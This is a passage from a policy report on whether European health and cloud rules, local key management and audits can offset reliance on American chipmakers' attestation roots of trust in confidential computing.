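gematik does not prescribe a chip and gives Intel SGX and AMD SEV as examples. The known deployments use Intel. According to Edgeless Systems' *Case study*, the German company's software runs on Intel processors in a record system that it built with IBM for up to 50 million people, including members of the large insurers AOK, Barmer and Techniker Krankenkasse. Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Identity* describes a service for digital health cards that processes data in SGX on servers in Germany. Eisoldt and colleagues note that gematik requires TEEs for such identity services too, partly so that the companies running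 them cannot build profiles of users.

Electronic prescriptions also depend on SGX, as Kuntze (2025) notes in a critical lecture in *Daten in der Gesundheitswirtschaft*. Kuntze objects that the server works on unencrypted prescriptions, so they lack end-to-end protection, and that SGX is considered broken and has been deprecated since 2021. Intel did withdraw SGX from its newer consumer processors, but kept it in its server range. ANSSI acknowledges the many flaws researchers have found in SGX, but adds that ten years of use have given people a better understanding of its limits. It also finds that some clouds let customers control all the code in an SGX enclave, but none allows this for a confidential virtual machine.

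None of gematik's seven properties deals with a chipmaker that signs a false report. The IBM system is close to the worst combination for resisting the US government, because one American company helped to build it and another, Intel, provides the key used to authenticate its processors. If IBM also runs the servers, the US government could in principle pressure both companies. gematik's role in registering the software is a real domestic control, but the HSM still has to rely on Intel's signature.

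After commissioning Fraunhofer SIT's security analysis, *Abschlussbericht Sicherheitsanalyse ePA für alle*, gematik announced that the new electronic patient record was secure. heise online's *Expert opinion on electronic patient files* questioned the types of attacker in the analysis and reported that gematik had dismissed some critical points as irrelevant or outside its jurisdiction.

### Other German authorities and the Swiss NCSC

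Germany's data protection authorities are more cautious than its health agency. In the resolution *Confidential Cloud Computing* (June 16, 2025), their joint conference, the DSK, objects to advertising that suggests data can stay secret even from the cloud operator. An operator has physical access to the machines and many ways to manipulate them. The DSK recommends the technology as an extra layer of protection against other customers and individual insiders, but advises customers to assume in general that the operator can access the data.

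The DSK also says that data is truly secret from the operator only if it is always encrypted and the operator can neither learn nor use the key. The operator must also show that it can never interfere with the encryption, for instance by substituting its own key. The authorities warn that the technology loses its promised effect if the operator has to give a third party physical access, or has to hand over or replace keys or certificates in the hardware. They do not mention any particular government, but a secret legal order could obviously impose such an obligation.

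The BSI has addressed confidential computing through its audit rules. BSI's *Criteria catalogue C5* explains that C5 sets minimum security requirements for cloud providers and that independent auditors check whether providers meet them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*, the 2026 edition has 168 criteria, including new ones on confidential computing, and applies to audits that begin on or after June 1, 2027. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* places the new controls in the section on a provider's operations. A clean C5 audit would therefore be much stronger evidence about how a provider runs its service than about the processor or the company that signs the processor's attestations.

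In *Fragenkatalog, hier* (2019), written for a Bundestag hearing, the BSI said that Germany and Europe depended heavily on the United States, especially for software, and on China, especially for hardware. For AI servers, much of the hardware dependence is also on the United States.

The Swiss NCSC is the most favourable of these agencies. In May 2025 it wrote that there was no technical reason not to use confidential computing, and that organisations should adopt it for security-critical applications wherever possible and affordable. It considers the technology valuable for digital sovereignty because customers need to trust the cloud provider less, but states that they must trust the TEE's vendor instead.

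The NCSC judges that it would be extremely difficult for a cloud provider and a hardware supplier to break a TEE together, let alone keep it secret, but gives no detailed argument. The judgement is plausible for two companies acting on their own, since both would risk their business for little gain. It is less convincing if one government can order both to cooperate and forbid them to talk about it. Switzerland has its own counterexample in Crypto AG, where a foreign intelligence service and a hardware maker cooperated for almost fifty years.

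### Excluding the operator and resisting a foreign state

gematik requires TEEs so that an operator cannot read patients' data, while ANSSI says that TEEs will not stop a determined operator and do not satisfy the French rules on foreign law. Most of the conflict disappears once the attackers are separated. Suppose an employee of the company that runs a German record system wants to look up a neighbour's diagnosis. The employee finds only encrypted memory and encrypted files, and the HSM withholds its keys from any software that gematik has not approved. This is the operator that gematik chiefly wants to exclude, and its design is well suited to the task. The same design would fail if the US government could direct both Intel and the operator, because the HSM would accept a false TEE's report and release the keys.

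ANSSI and gematik still disagree about an insider with full control of the servers. gematik expects a VAU to stop such an insider, while ANSSI advises against relying on a TEE to do so. They disagree partly because they were assessing different systems. ANSSI was writing mainly about general-purpose clouds, where customers cannot check all the software. gematik approves a small number of single-purpose systems with known hardware and an independent assessor. But these controls do not remove the flaws that researchers keep finding in the processors, and on this point ANSSI has the stronger case.

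Germany's older patient record protected better against both insiders and foreign governments. Documents arrived encrypted, so anyone who broke into the VAU would have obtained metadata but no readable documents. The new record gives doctors faster access and lets the server search and process the documents it stores, but this makes their secrecy depend on the processor and on Intel's signature.

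## What do European cloud rules demand of the chips?

European cloud rules mostly regulate who owns and runs a cloud service, and place almost no requirements on its processors. A provider can meet France's strict standard with American chips, and the cloud law that the European Commission proposed in June 2026 excludes hardware from its sovereignty criteria. However, the Commission's scoring framework for its own purchases takes some account of where chips and firmware come from, and a proposed cybersecurity law would let the EU ban components from high-risk suppliers.

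### SecNumCloud 3.2

ANSSI published version 3.2 of SecNumCloud in March 2022. Section 19.6, on protection against non-European law, first requires the provider to have its seat in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.

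The section also applies when the provider uses a non-European company's services. That company must have no technical means of accessing customers' data or technical records about customers, such as logs and certificates. The provider must also be able to keep its service running without that company, either through its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies.

None of these rules concerns where a chip comes from. Read literally, the ban on technical access might cover chipmakers, because whoever signs a processor's firmware may have a way into its memory. ANSSI evidently does not read it that way, since the French clouds it has qualified run on Intel and AMD processors. Even if the continuity rule applied to hardware, it would add little, because AMD and Intel would count as alternative suppliers although the US government can stop both from supplying chips.

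The French position is more coherent than it looks. ANSSI does not accept confidential computing as a substitute for section 19.6, so a qualified provider does not rely on an American signature to show that American law cannot reach it. The ownership rules also exclude US-linked operators, whose help makes a false attestation report much easier to use. However, they do not protect providers against a chipmaker that withholds firmware or stops selling chips.

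### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

In October 2025 the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender under which EU institutions would buy up to €180 million of cloud services over six years. Unlike SecNumCloud, which a service either passes or fails, the framework gives each service a score. Bidders must first reach a minimum level, on a scale from 0 to 4, for each of eight objectives. The Commission then weights the results. Supply chain counts for 20 per cent; strategic, operational and technological sovereignty for 15 per cent each; legal matters, data and AI, and security for 10 per cent each; and environmental sustainability for 5 per cent.

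The supply-chain objective covers where key hardware comes from, who writes the firmware and which country's law governs it. It comes closer to addressing the root of trust than any other European cloud rule, but it does not cover who holds the keys that sign attestation reports.

The rules probably have little effect on which chips the institutions use. A bidder with American processors loses some of the 20 per cent, but its competitors mostly use the same processors and lose the same points. The highest level allows no critical dependency on anyone outside the EU, which an AI server with American chips could hardly satisfy, so a buyer that wants any bids for AI computing has to set a lower minimum.

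### The four Union assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill dated June 3, would give the whole EU one set of grades. The Commission says EU providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, and that three foreign companies now control more than 70 per cent of it.

The grades, called *Union assurance levels*, apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. A ministry that owns and runs its servers does not need a grade for them, whatever chips they contain. Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the criteria.

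| Level | Who may run the service | Foreign software | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any provider established in the EU, including a foreign-owned one | No specific controls | Self-assessment |
| 2 | As level 1, but a foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Allowed, with source code audits, blocks on remote tampering and a plan for switching to something else | Independent audit |
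| 3 | EU-controlled providers with EU citizens as staff; foreign control only from countries the Commission has approved | As level 2 | Independent audit |
| 4 | EU-controlled providers with EU citizens as staff, without exception | No foreign company or state may have effective control over a component | Independent audit |

Providers at every level must keep their infrastructure in the EU, unless a customer at level 1 requires otherwise. Once a European cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services exists, providers will also need a certificate of the "substantial" grade at levels 2 and 3 and of the "high" grade at level 4.

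Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Member states would then assess which public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice and policing, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inappropriate. It expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

Level 1 includes one test of foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, but the United States has no general equivalent. An American company can therefore pass the test, while a Chinese one would fail it.

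The United States would find it much harder to get approval for level 3. Under Article 18 (which Annex II miscites as Article 19), an approved country must not have measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. It also must not have measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models nine days after the Commission published the bill looks like a clear example of the kind of measure Article 18 is meant to exclude.

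### Does level 4 require European hardware?

Legal summaries describe level 4 as a test of who controls the software, and the text supports them. Press reports have said that level 4 in effect requires hardware made in the EU, but the first paragraph of Annex II applies the criteria to software and puts hardware "outside of the scope". The level 4 criterion forbids foreign *effective control* over software components, which includes the ability to materially influence a component's technical evolution, maintenance priorities, security fixes and long-term continuity. A provider could therefore reach level 4 with American chips, as long as nobody outside the EU had that kind of control over its software.

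This condition is very hard for an AI service to meet. NVIDIA's GPUs need NVIDIA's driver, and most AI programs use them through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. NVIDIA decides which features to add, which flaws to fix and how long to support each chip, so it very likely has effective control. A provider that only rents out machines might leave customers to install the driver, but one that hosts a model for a ministry has to run the driver as part of its service. The press reports therefore misstate the criterion, but they are nearly right about its effect on a hosted AI service that uses NVIDIA GPUs.

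Firmware is harder to classify. Annex II takes its definitions from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, which defines software as the part of an electronic system that consists of computer code. Firmware is computer code, and only the chipmaker can sign the parts that matter to attestation. If firmware counts as software here, no server with an AMD, Intel or NVIDIA chip can reach level 4, and excluding hardware achieves almost nothing. That is a good reason to think the Commission meant to exclude firmware along with the chip.

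The list of audit evidence in Annex III makes this slightly less clear. Under the software criterion, auditors should check that a provider's procedures cover changes to firmware and to the BIOS, the program that starts a server. This check is meant to prevent remote tampering, not to establish who controls the firmware's development, but a strict auditor could cite it. Parliament and the Council could clarify the point by adding one sentence.

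Several lines in Annex III closely follow the supply-chain part of the 2025 framework, including those on the origin of software and the degree of reliance on non-EU vendors. The bill has no equivalent of the framework's lines on where hardware comes from and which law governs firmware. On chips, the Commission has therefore proposed a weaker rule for all of Europe's public bodies than it wrote for its own tender.

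The Commission could change the exclusion of hardware fairly easily because it is in an annex, which the Commission must review at least every 18 months and may amend by a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. If European AI chips became good enough, the Commission could try to bring hardware into the criteria without proposing a new law.

### Level 2 and licensed American chips

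Level 2 matters most to American cloud companies, because it is the highest level open to them unless the Commission approves the United States. To reach it, a foreign-controlled provider must show, among other things, that nobody uses that control to make it comply with foreign sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless EU or national law accepts them as legitimate.

Suppose two clouds in Frankfurt, one American-owned and one German-owned, use GPUs that the US government licensed for export on condition that certain customers never get access. (A later section covers actual licence conditions.) The German provider can comply with the licence without risking its level, because the condition on trade controls applies only to foreign-controlled companies.

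Whether the American provider keeps level 2 depends on how an auditor reads the text. The rule is most obviously aimed at an American parent company that tells its European subsidiary to drop a customer under US sanctions. A licence condition is different because it comes with the chips and binds whoever buys them. On a narrow reading, the American provider can also observe the licence and keep level 2. On a broad reading, it fails because it is complying with an equivalent foreign measure, although its German competitor passes with the same chips under the same licence.

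The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the criterion concerns how a foreign owner exercises control over the provider. But under that reading, a public body that the licence excludes could lose its AI service from either company. Moving up to level 3 would not help, since a provider at that level can use the same licensed chips.

A second condition might affect the chipmaker indirectly. The foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign states and companies from disrupting its service, and the text does not limit this to the provider's own parent company. If the service requires attestation, the chipmaker could stop new workloads from starting by withholding collateral, which is signed data rather than hardware. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask what the provider would do without it. The German provider would not have to answer that question, though it would face the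 same risk.

Annex III also directs auditors to look beyond shares to commercial links that give someone a similar degree of influence, such as very important long-term supply agreements combined with structural ties. A European cloud that buys all its GPUs from one American chipmaker probably wouldn't be considered foreign-controlled for that reason alone. But if the chipmaker has also invested in the company and has a say in its decisions, an auditor might conclude that the cloud is under foreign control.

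The criteria also require providers to prevent foreign access to customers' data. Annex II does not mention attestation or TEEs, and the only reference to the technology in the annexes is the phrase "secure execution environments" in a list of research goals. But an American provider that has to prove its parent company cannot read the data will be tempted to offer confidential computing as evidence. If the operator and the root of trust are both American, this is weak evidence that the US government cannot get access, but the criteria do not require the auditor to examine the root because hardware is out of scope.

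The rules may also affect how a provider checks attestation. At levels 2 and 3, customer data, including telemetry and metadata, has to stay in the EU unless the customer explicitly requires otherwise. At level 4, this requirement covers only data that a risk assessment finds sensitive. A provider that sends GPU evidence to a chipmaker's online service might have to show that the service processes the evidence in the EU or that the evidence reveals nothing about customers. A provider that checks the evidence locally would not have to show either.

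### The exemption and the credit for European hardware

In exceptional cases, Article 30(4) lets a public body disregard the levels, but the body has to justify its decision. It can do this if no recognised service can supply what it needs and no reasonable alternative exists, as long as it didn't cause the problem by writing its requirements too narrowly. It can also do this if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or if following the rules would cost disproportionately more.

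AI computing is a likely candidate for the exemption. If a defence ministry needed a hosted model at level 4 and no provider could run NVIDIA's software at that level, the ministry could argue that no suitable service existed. Article 30(4) does not then require it to take the next level down, so it could buy a service with no recognised level, including one from an American company. The exemption is sensible while Europe has so few alternatives, because without it a ministry might have to do without the service. But the strictest level may then have the least effect on the services that depend most on American technology.

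Article 32 does give bidders some credit for using European hardware. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they must consider how far each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI industry. One of the four criteria is that the bidder uses, as far as feasible, critical computing, storage and networking components designed or manufactured in the EU. If that isn't feasible, the bidder can get credit for foreign components that improve security of supply.

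This credit must not decide who wins the contract. The Commission suggests at most 15 of 120 points (12.5 per cent) for all four criteria together. If a buyer divided those points evenly, European components would earn at most 3.75, which would rarely make up for slower or more expensive chips. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other civil society groups, wants buyers to give the whole criterion significant weight.

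Giving EU components more weight would help European chipmakers, but it would not necessarily change the root of trust. A component qualifies if it was designed or manufactured in the EU. Intel makes some of its server processors in Ireland, and these could qualify even though their attestation certificates lead back to Intel in the United States. A buyer concerned about attestation would need to award points based on who holds the signing keys, which the bill does not mention.

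### High-risk suppliers under the Cybersecurity Act 2

The Cybersecurity Act 2, a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026, is the only one of these instruments that could forbid a chip. The memorandum to the cloud bill presents the two proposals as complementary, with the cloud bill covering sovereign services and the revised Cybersecurity Act covering the trustworthiness of the hardware and software supply chain.

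Under the proposal, the EU would first assess the risks in a supply chain and identify its key assets. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, on evidence such as laws that force companies to report flaws early, a lack of independent courts, or hostile hacking from its territory. Companies under that country's control could then become *high-risk suppliers*, and operators in critical sectors might have to keep those suppliers' components out of their key assets. The proposal grew out of Europe's long argument over Huawei's equipment in mobile networks, and it names no country.

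In principle the Commission could designate the United States, and a lawyer could build a case on the considerable power American law gives the government over chipmakers. This is very unlikely, because the criteria fit China much better and a ban on American processors would close most of Europe's own data centres. The law would probably make Europe more dependent on American roots of trust, since it could remove Chinese AI chips, the main alternative, from critical sectors.

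### Parliament and the Council in late 2026

The cloud bill is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament's political groups were still choosing their negotiators in the summer. In July, Magenta (2026) reported in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* that the Socialists and Democrats had named Nicola Zingaretti.

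By November, Parliament had a draft report, which Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) described as an attempt to reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI. Members want the law to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

The draft would also extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services. The Commission's text lets these companies assess their own risks, though the Commission can require an assessment in particular cases. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms industry's association welcomed the draft's general direction but urged caution about this extension. Connect Europe (2026) calls for "ambitious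 but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. If the extension becomes law, power companies and banks could face the same uncertainty about firmware and drivers as ministries.

Opinion on the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act divides largely by where companies come from. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on November 18, found that several European groups support the bill, while the critics who consider it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. Eurosmart (2026), which represents Europe's cybersecurity industry, welcomed it as a way to reduce strategic dependencies. Peters's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) set out the objections of the CCIA, a technology trade association, on the day the Commission published the bill. At the end of November, LeMagIT's *CADA Act*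 (2026) judged that the draft strongly favoured European providers but that the final text might drop this advantage.

The law will not affect public bodies soon. It would apply one year after it enters into force, and member states would have that same year to complete their first risk assessments. A body that then had to change providers would get up to 12 months to do so. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed in 2027, some migrations could run into 2029.

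### Ownership tests or technical safeguards

ICLE, whose brief on the Anthropic order was discussed earlier, argues that Europe should rely on technical safeguards and put less weight on who owns a provider. This argument has considerable merit because ownership is a crude measure of security. A badly run European cloud can leak data that a well-run American one would protect.

But technical safeguards cannot fully replace ownership tests while the chips are American. An ownership test does not apply to the chip, but it makes an American root of trust safer to use because it makes it harder for the US government to get the operator's help with a false attestation report. Level 3 includes such a test, so a ministry that fears American access to its data has a better reason to choose Level 3 than ICLE acknowledges. ICLE's argument is stronger if the ministry mainly fears losing the service,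 because a European-owned operator's chips still depend on American support.

### Management engines

In May 2026 the technology news site The Register reported another gap, which is that the management engines inside processors are not certified. A *management engine* is a small separate computer built into a server's processor or chipset. It runs its own firmware, which the chipmaker signs, and starts before the operating system. Intel calls its version the Management Engine, and AMD calls its version the Secure Processor. Both have extensive access to the machine, and the operating system cannot inspect what they do.

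Critics object that Europe may certify a cloud as sovereign while each of its servers contains a computer that only an American company can program, and none of the rules above prevents this. The Commission could reply that nearly every server on the market has such a computer, so a ban would leave public bodies with almost nothing to buy. An operator can also make the computer much harder to use remotely by keeping the servers' management connections on a separate network and blocking unexpected traffic.

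Isolation protects fairly well against remote control, but not against a malicious update that the operator installs itself. Removing the engine is not realistic either. In 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns off most of Intel's engine once the computer has started. Intel said it had added the setting for manufacturers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme, and that it did not officially support it. On AMD's servers, the engine also signs attestation reports, so even if an owner could switch it off, doing so would disable confidential computing as well.

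Independent certification would be more useful than a ban. A laboratory with access to the firmware could look for flaws and hidden functions, and the EU could require such certification at levels 3 and 4 without excluding American chips in principle. The chipmakers would have to agree to it, and the laboratory would have to review each firmware update.

### The case that the bill preserves the status quo

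Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint to the CCIA's in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report published with the think tank Open Future. They argue that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up an open-source, interoperable European alternative. They say the Commission describes dependence on foreign clouds as a sovereignty problem but addresses it with the methods of information security regulation. They also criticise the rule that only activities that help preserve public order need more than level 1, a level American companies can meet by assessing themselves.

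The threshold has a legal purpose. The EU has promised other parties to the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement access to many of its public contracts, but the agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. The European Commission relies on that exception to justify restricting who may bid. A requirement that every school and town hall use a European-controlled cloud would be much easier to challenge. Even so, Warso and Irion are probably right about the result, because American providers could keep most public customers at level 1 and compete for many of the rest at level 2.

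Their criticism could go further on chips. A European provider that takes a level 3 contract from an American one will most likely buy the same American processors and GPUs, so the chipmakers will sell just as many chips and keep their signing keys. Only the research programme in Annex I aims directly to change this, by building AI servers around semiconductors designed and made in the EU.

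## Can local keys and audit rights make up for a foreign root of trust?

Local keys and audit rights only partly make up for a foreign root of trust. A buyer that keeps its own keys and runs its own verifier can stop the cloud operator from deciding when to decrypt its data, and can keep working for a while if an American company withdraws support. But the buyer still can't tell a genuine attestation report from a false one that the chipmaker has certified. Audits can find badly written firmware, but they reveal little about how a company uses its signing keys.

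### Customer-supplied keys and keys held outside the cloud

Many clouds let customers supply their own encryption keys. On Azure, as Microsoft describes it, a customer generates a key in its own hardware security module (HSM) and imports it into Azure's key service. The customer knows that the key was properly generated and can keep a copy, but the provider's equipment now holds the key too. ANSSI objects that the customer still relies on the provider's key service and has to trust the provider to use the key correctly.

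A stricter arrangement keeps the customer's key out of the cloud. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a version opened to selected customers in July 2026. Azure encrypts stored data with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second one that never leaves the customer's HSM. To read the data, Azure sends the encrypted data key to the customer's HSM, which decrypts and returns it. According to Entrust's *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* (2026), which promotes the company's own HSMs for this purpose, the requests pass through a proxy run by the customer. The customer can disconnect the HSM at any time, and Azure then cannot decrypt any more data keys.

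This arrangement protects the data if somebody copies Azure's disks, but it gives much less protection against Microsoft or a government that can give Microsoft orders. The connection proves that a request comes from Azure, but the HSM doesn't check which machine will use the data or what software it is running. A request made to comply with a secret court order could look like any other. Disconnecting the HSM also cannot take back data that Azure has already decrypted. The arrangement fails the test set by Germany's data protection authorities because the operator can still use the key.

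Microsoft's external key feature covers only stored data, and the company recommends it only where regulations or contracts require keys outside the cloud, because it adds work and risk without raising the basic level of security. The customer also becomes responsible for keeping its HSM and proxy running. ANSSI warns that with any outside key service, the whole system stops if the cloud, the key service or the link between them fails.

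### A ministry with its own key and verifier

Keys held outside the cloud provider become more useful when the customer releases them only to a machine that has passed attestation. It then matters who runs the verifier. Microsoft cites its own attestation service as an example of a suitable verifier on Azure, and Azure's key services can release secrets based on its result. Practical CoCo's *Key Release*, part of a guide to confidential containers, says Amazon's key service also relies on Amazon's own verifier, which customers cannot inspect. EuroCloud Deutschland, a German industry association, advised in January 2025 that the operator and the verifier should ideally belong to different organisations.

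Suppose a ministry follows that advice. It rents servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs from a domestic cloud company, and keeps an HSM, a verifier and a key service in its own building. IONOS's *Attest a Confidential VM*, from a German cloud company, documents a similar design for AMD processors. With GPUs added, it would work like this:

1. The ministry builds its software image, encrypts the disk and calculates the fingerprint that an unaltered copy should produce. It puts the disk key in its HSM and downloads the chipmakers' collateral.
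2. The operator starts the virtual machine. A small program runs before the encrypted disk is open, creates a temporary pair of keys and gets a nonce from the ministry. The processor then signs a report that contains the nonce, the fingerprint and a hash of the temporary public key. The GPUs sign their own reports.
3. The ministry's verifier follows the signatures up to AMD's and NVIDIA's root certificates. It also compares the nonce, the fingerprint and the firmware versions with the values it expects.
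4. If everything matches, the HSM releases the disk key. The key service encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine opens its disk and starts work. If a check fails or the machine cannot reach the ministry, it does not start.

The outcome of the third step depends on the American root. An attacker can copy the nonce and the expected fingerprint but not a chip's signature, and AMD's certificates determine which signatures count as genuine. If AMD has certified the attacker's key, and the attacker has the operator's help or can redirect the connection, the ministry's verifier may find nothing wrong.

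The HSM then releases the disk key, as it was designed to do. The attacker can decrypt the ministry's reply because the false report contains the attacker's temporary public key. The HSM's tamper resistance and location do not prevent this. The ministry can refuse later requests, but it cannot take back the disk key, and anyone who has that key and a copy of the disk can read the data at any time. Encrypting the disk again with a new key would not protect copies already made. The ministry can limit the loss by using a separate key for each set of files and releasing only the keys a job needs.

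### When the stored collateral expires

Local verification helps more against withdrawal. If the ministry's servers had Intel processors and Intel stopped supplying collateral just after a download on March 1, the downloaded files would expire on March 31, assuming the 30-day validity that Intel (2023) describes as common. A standard verifier would then reject any virtual machine that restarted. On IONOS's cloud, for example, every restart requires a new attestation, so a routine operating system update could leave a service unable to start.

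The ministry doesn't have to accept this result, because Intel's verification software reports expiry as a separate value that the verifier's owner may ignore. The ministry could then keep starting its machines, but it wouldn't learn of new flaws or revoked keys. For a few weeks during a political dispute, that is probably better than closing the service.

Revocation data for GPUs may expire much sooner. A September 2024 sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, confirming that NVIDIA had not revoked a certificate, was valid for only 24 hours. Monthly deliveries would be too infrequent for such replies. A ministry with isolated servers would have to accept expired replies unless NVIDIA's on-premises cache supplied longer-lasting data.

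The chipmaker also decides when the certificates used to sign the collateral expire and when it stops servicing a processor. Before one of Intel's signing certificates expired in May 2025, a customer asked on Intel's public forum when the company would replace it (jun_kimura_dc, in *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*). Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, checking it against Intel's newest collateral no longer gives any positive result. A government that keeps servers for longer than Intel supports them has to override this check as well, and the servers get no more security fixes.

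### Does any HSM now check attestation reports itself?

In the ministry's design, an ordinary server runs the verifier and controls whether the HSM releases the key. An intruder who took over that server could approve any machine. One solution would be an HSM that checks the report itself, but in October 2025 ANSSI wrote that no HSM could do this for a confidential virtual machine.

Two products have since come fairly close. *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes a system from Fortanix, a Californian company. One Fortanix service checks the reports from the processor and GPUs and issues a short-lived certificate. Fortanix's certified key manager checks that certificate before it releases a key, so it relies on the first service to check the reports. The first service also uses online services run by AMD, Intel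 and NVIDIA. A European ministry that bought the system would be trusting Fortanix as well as the American chipmakers.

The other product is ProvenHSM, from the French company ProvenRun. ProvenRun's *Total operational visibility* says the module locks a server's firmware, releases keys according to a policy and replaces reliance on attestation controlled by vendors. If it works as described, it could stop an operator from changing a server during a job. The company does not explain there how the module checks a processor's report, or how it could detect a hidden function in firmware signed by AMD or Intel.

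ANSSI's remark therefore still seems to hold for HSMs on general sale. An HSM that could check attestation reports itself would be a real improvement, because an intruder could no longer get keys by taking over the verifier's server. But it would still have to store AMD's root certificate to verify the reports, and it would still release the key if given the same false report.

### Requiring a second root

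A buyer could instead demand evidence from two roots. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published a design that adds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to each server. A TPM is a small, inexpensive security chip, and European companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics make them. A certificate authority chosen by the buyer certifies the TPM's key. The TPM and the authority then certify another key for a virtual TPM inside each protected virtual machine. The virtual TPM measures the software and signs its own report, which a verifier can require in addition to the processor's.

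If the buyer requires certificates from both AMD and its own authority, a false AMD certificate is no longer enough for an attacker. But this protection depends on the operator, because the virtual TPM's certificate request passes through the hypervisor, which the operator controls. An operator helping the attacker might obtain a certificate for a false machine unless the authority made further checks. Altered AMD firmware could also read the virtual TPM's key from protected memory. The second root is therefore most useful when the operator is honest, but in that case the attacker already has difficulty getting a false report to the ministry.

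CNCF reported that the design was in production on processors from the Chinese company Hygon and that developers were still adding support for AMD and Intel. The design also covers only the processor, so a buyer of AI servers would still depend on NVIDIA alone for the GPUs.

Running the same job on AMD and Intel machines and comparing the answers would not keep the data secret either. Each machine has to decrypt the data to work on it, so one false machine is enough to leak everything. The comparison could reveal a tampered result, which is useful for some purposes, but both of these roots are American anyway. (A later section considers roots that rival governments might share.)

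### What an audit can find

Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but someone still has to check what that software does. *Sovereign clouds*, by Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, argues that a measurement proves little if the customer cannot inspect the code and reproduce the build. Canonical has an interest in this argument because it sells support for open-source software, but the secret firmware that Eisoldt and colleagues found at the large clouds is evidence for it. Some providers are publishing more of their code. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, for example, announces that the company is open-sourcing the security module it builds into every new Azure server.

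Britain's experience with Huawei is some of the best evidence on what a government can learn from privileged access. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, a centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to evaluate the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. In 2020 the staff wrote 30 reports, 24 on single products, five on whole deployments by network operators and one on software quality.

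The centre found many faults in Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* said the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to its national security. A year later, Li and Soo reported for the South China Morning Post that the board had found further significant problems but had not attributed them to interference by the Chinese state. The following year, Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* described limited progress on repairs. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board said Huawei had fixed many individual faults, but its software quality had still not improved overall.

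It was harder to show that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks. This requires *binary equivalence*, meaning that compiling the reviewed source code produces the same program that the vendor delivers. According to Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*, Huawei promised this for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

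The audits also depended on Huawei's cooperation and on other governments. The HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the British agency's freedom to choose which products to examine. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain then ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because Huawei would have to switch to components whose security Britain might not be able to assess. American export rules therefore did more to end Huawei's role in 5G than the centre's findings did. The government has published no annual report on the centre since 2021, so the public has learned little about its work since then, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

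A similar centre for AMD, Intel or NVIDIA firmware would be worth having. Its staff could read the source code, compile it and compare the result with the file the chipmaker had signed. A ministry could then refuse to install any file that had not passed this check. This would make altered firmware much harder to use against a ministry that runs its own servers. The centre would also find ordinary flaws, which are probably a more common danger than sabotage.

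Reviewing the firmware would not expose false certificates, because a chipmaker can certify a chip that doesn't exist without changing the code. Reviewers would need access to the place where the company signs certificates and complete records of what it signs, and a secret order might require the company to leave something out of those records. Governments would also have trouble getting such access. Huawei cooperated because Britain could shut it out of a valuable market, but few countries could credibly threaten to stop buying NVIDIA's GPUs.

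### What cloud companies offer

American and European companies combine these remedies in different ways. The table compares three services by who controls each part.

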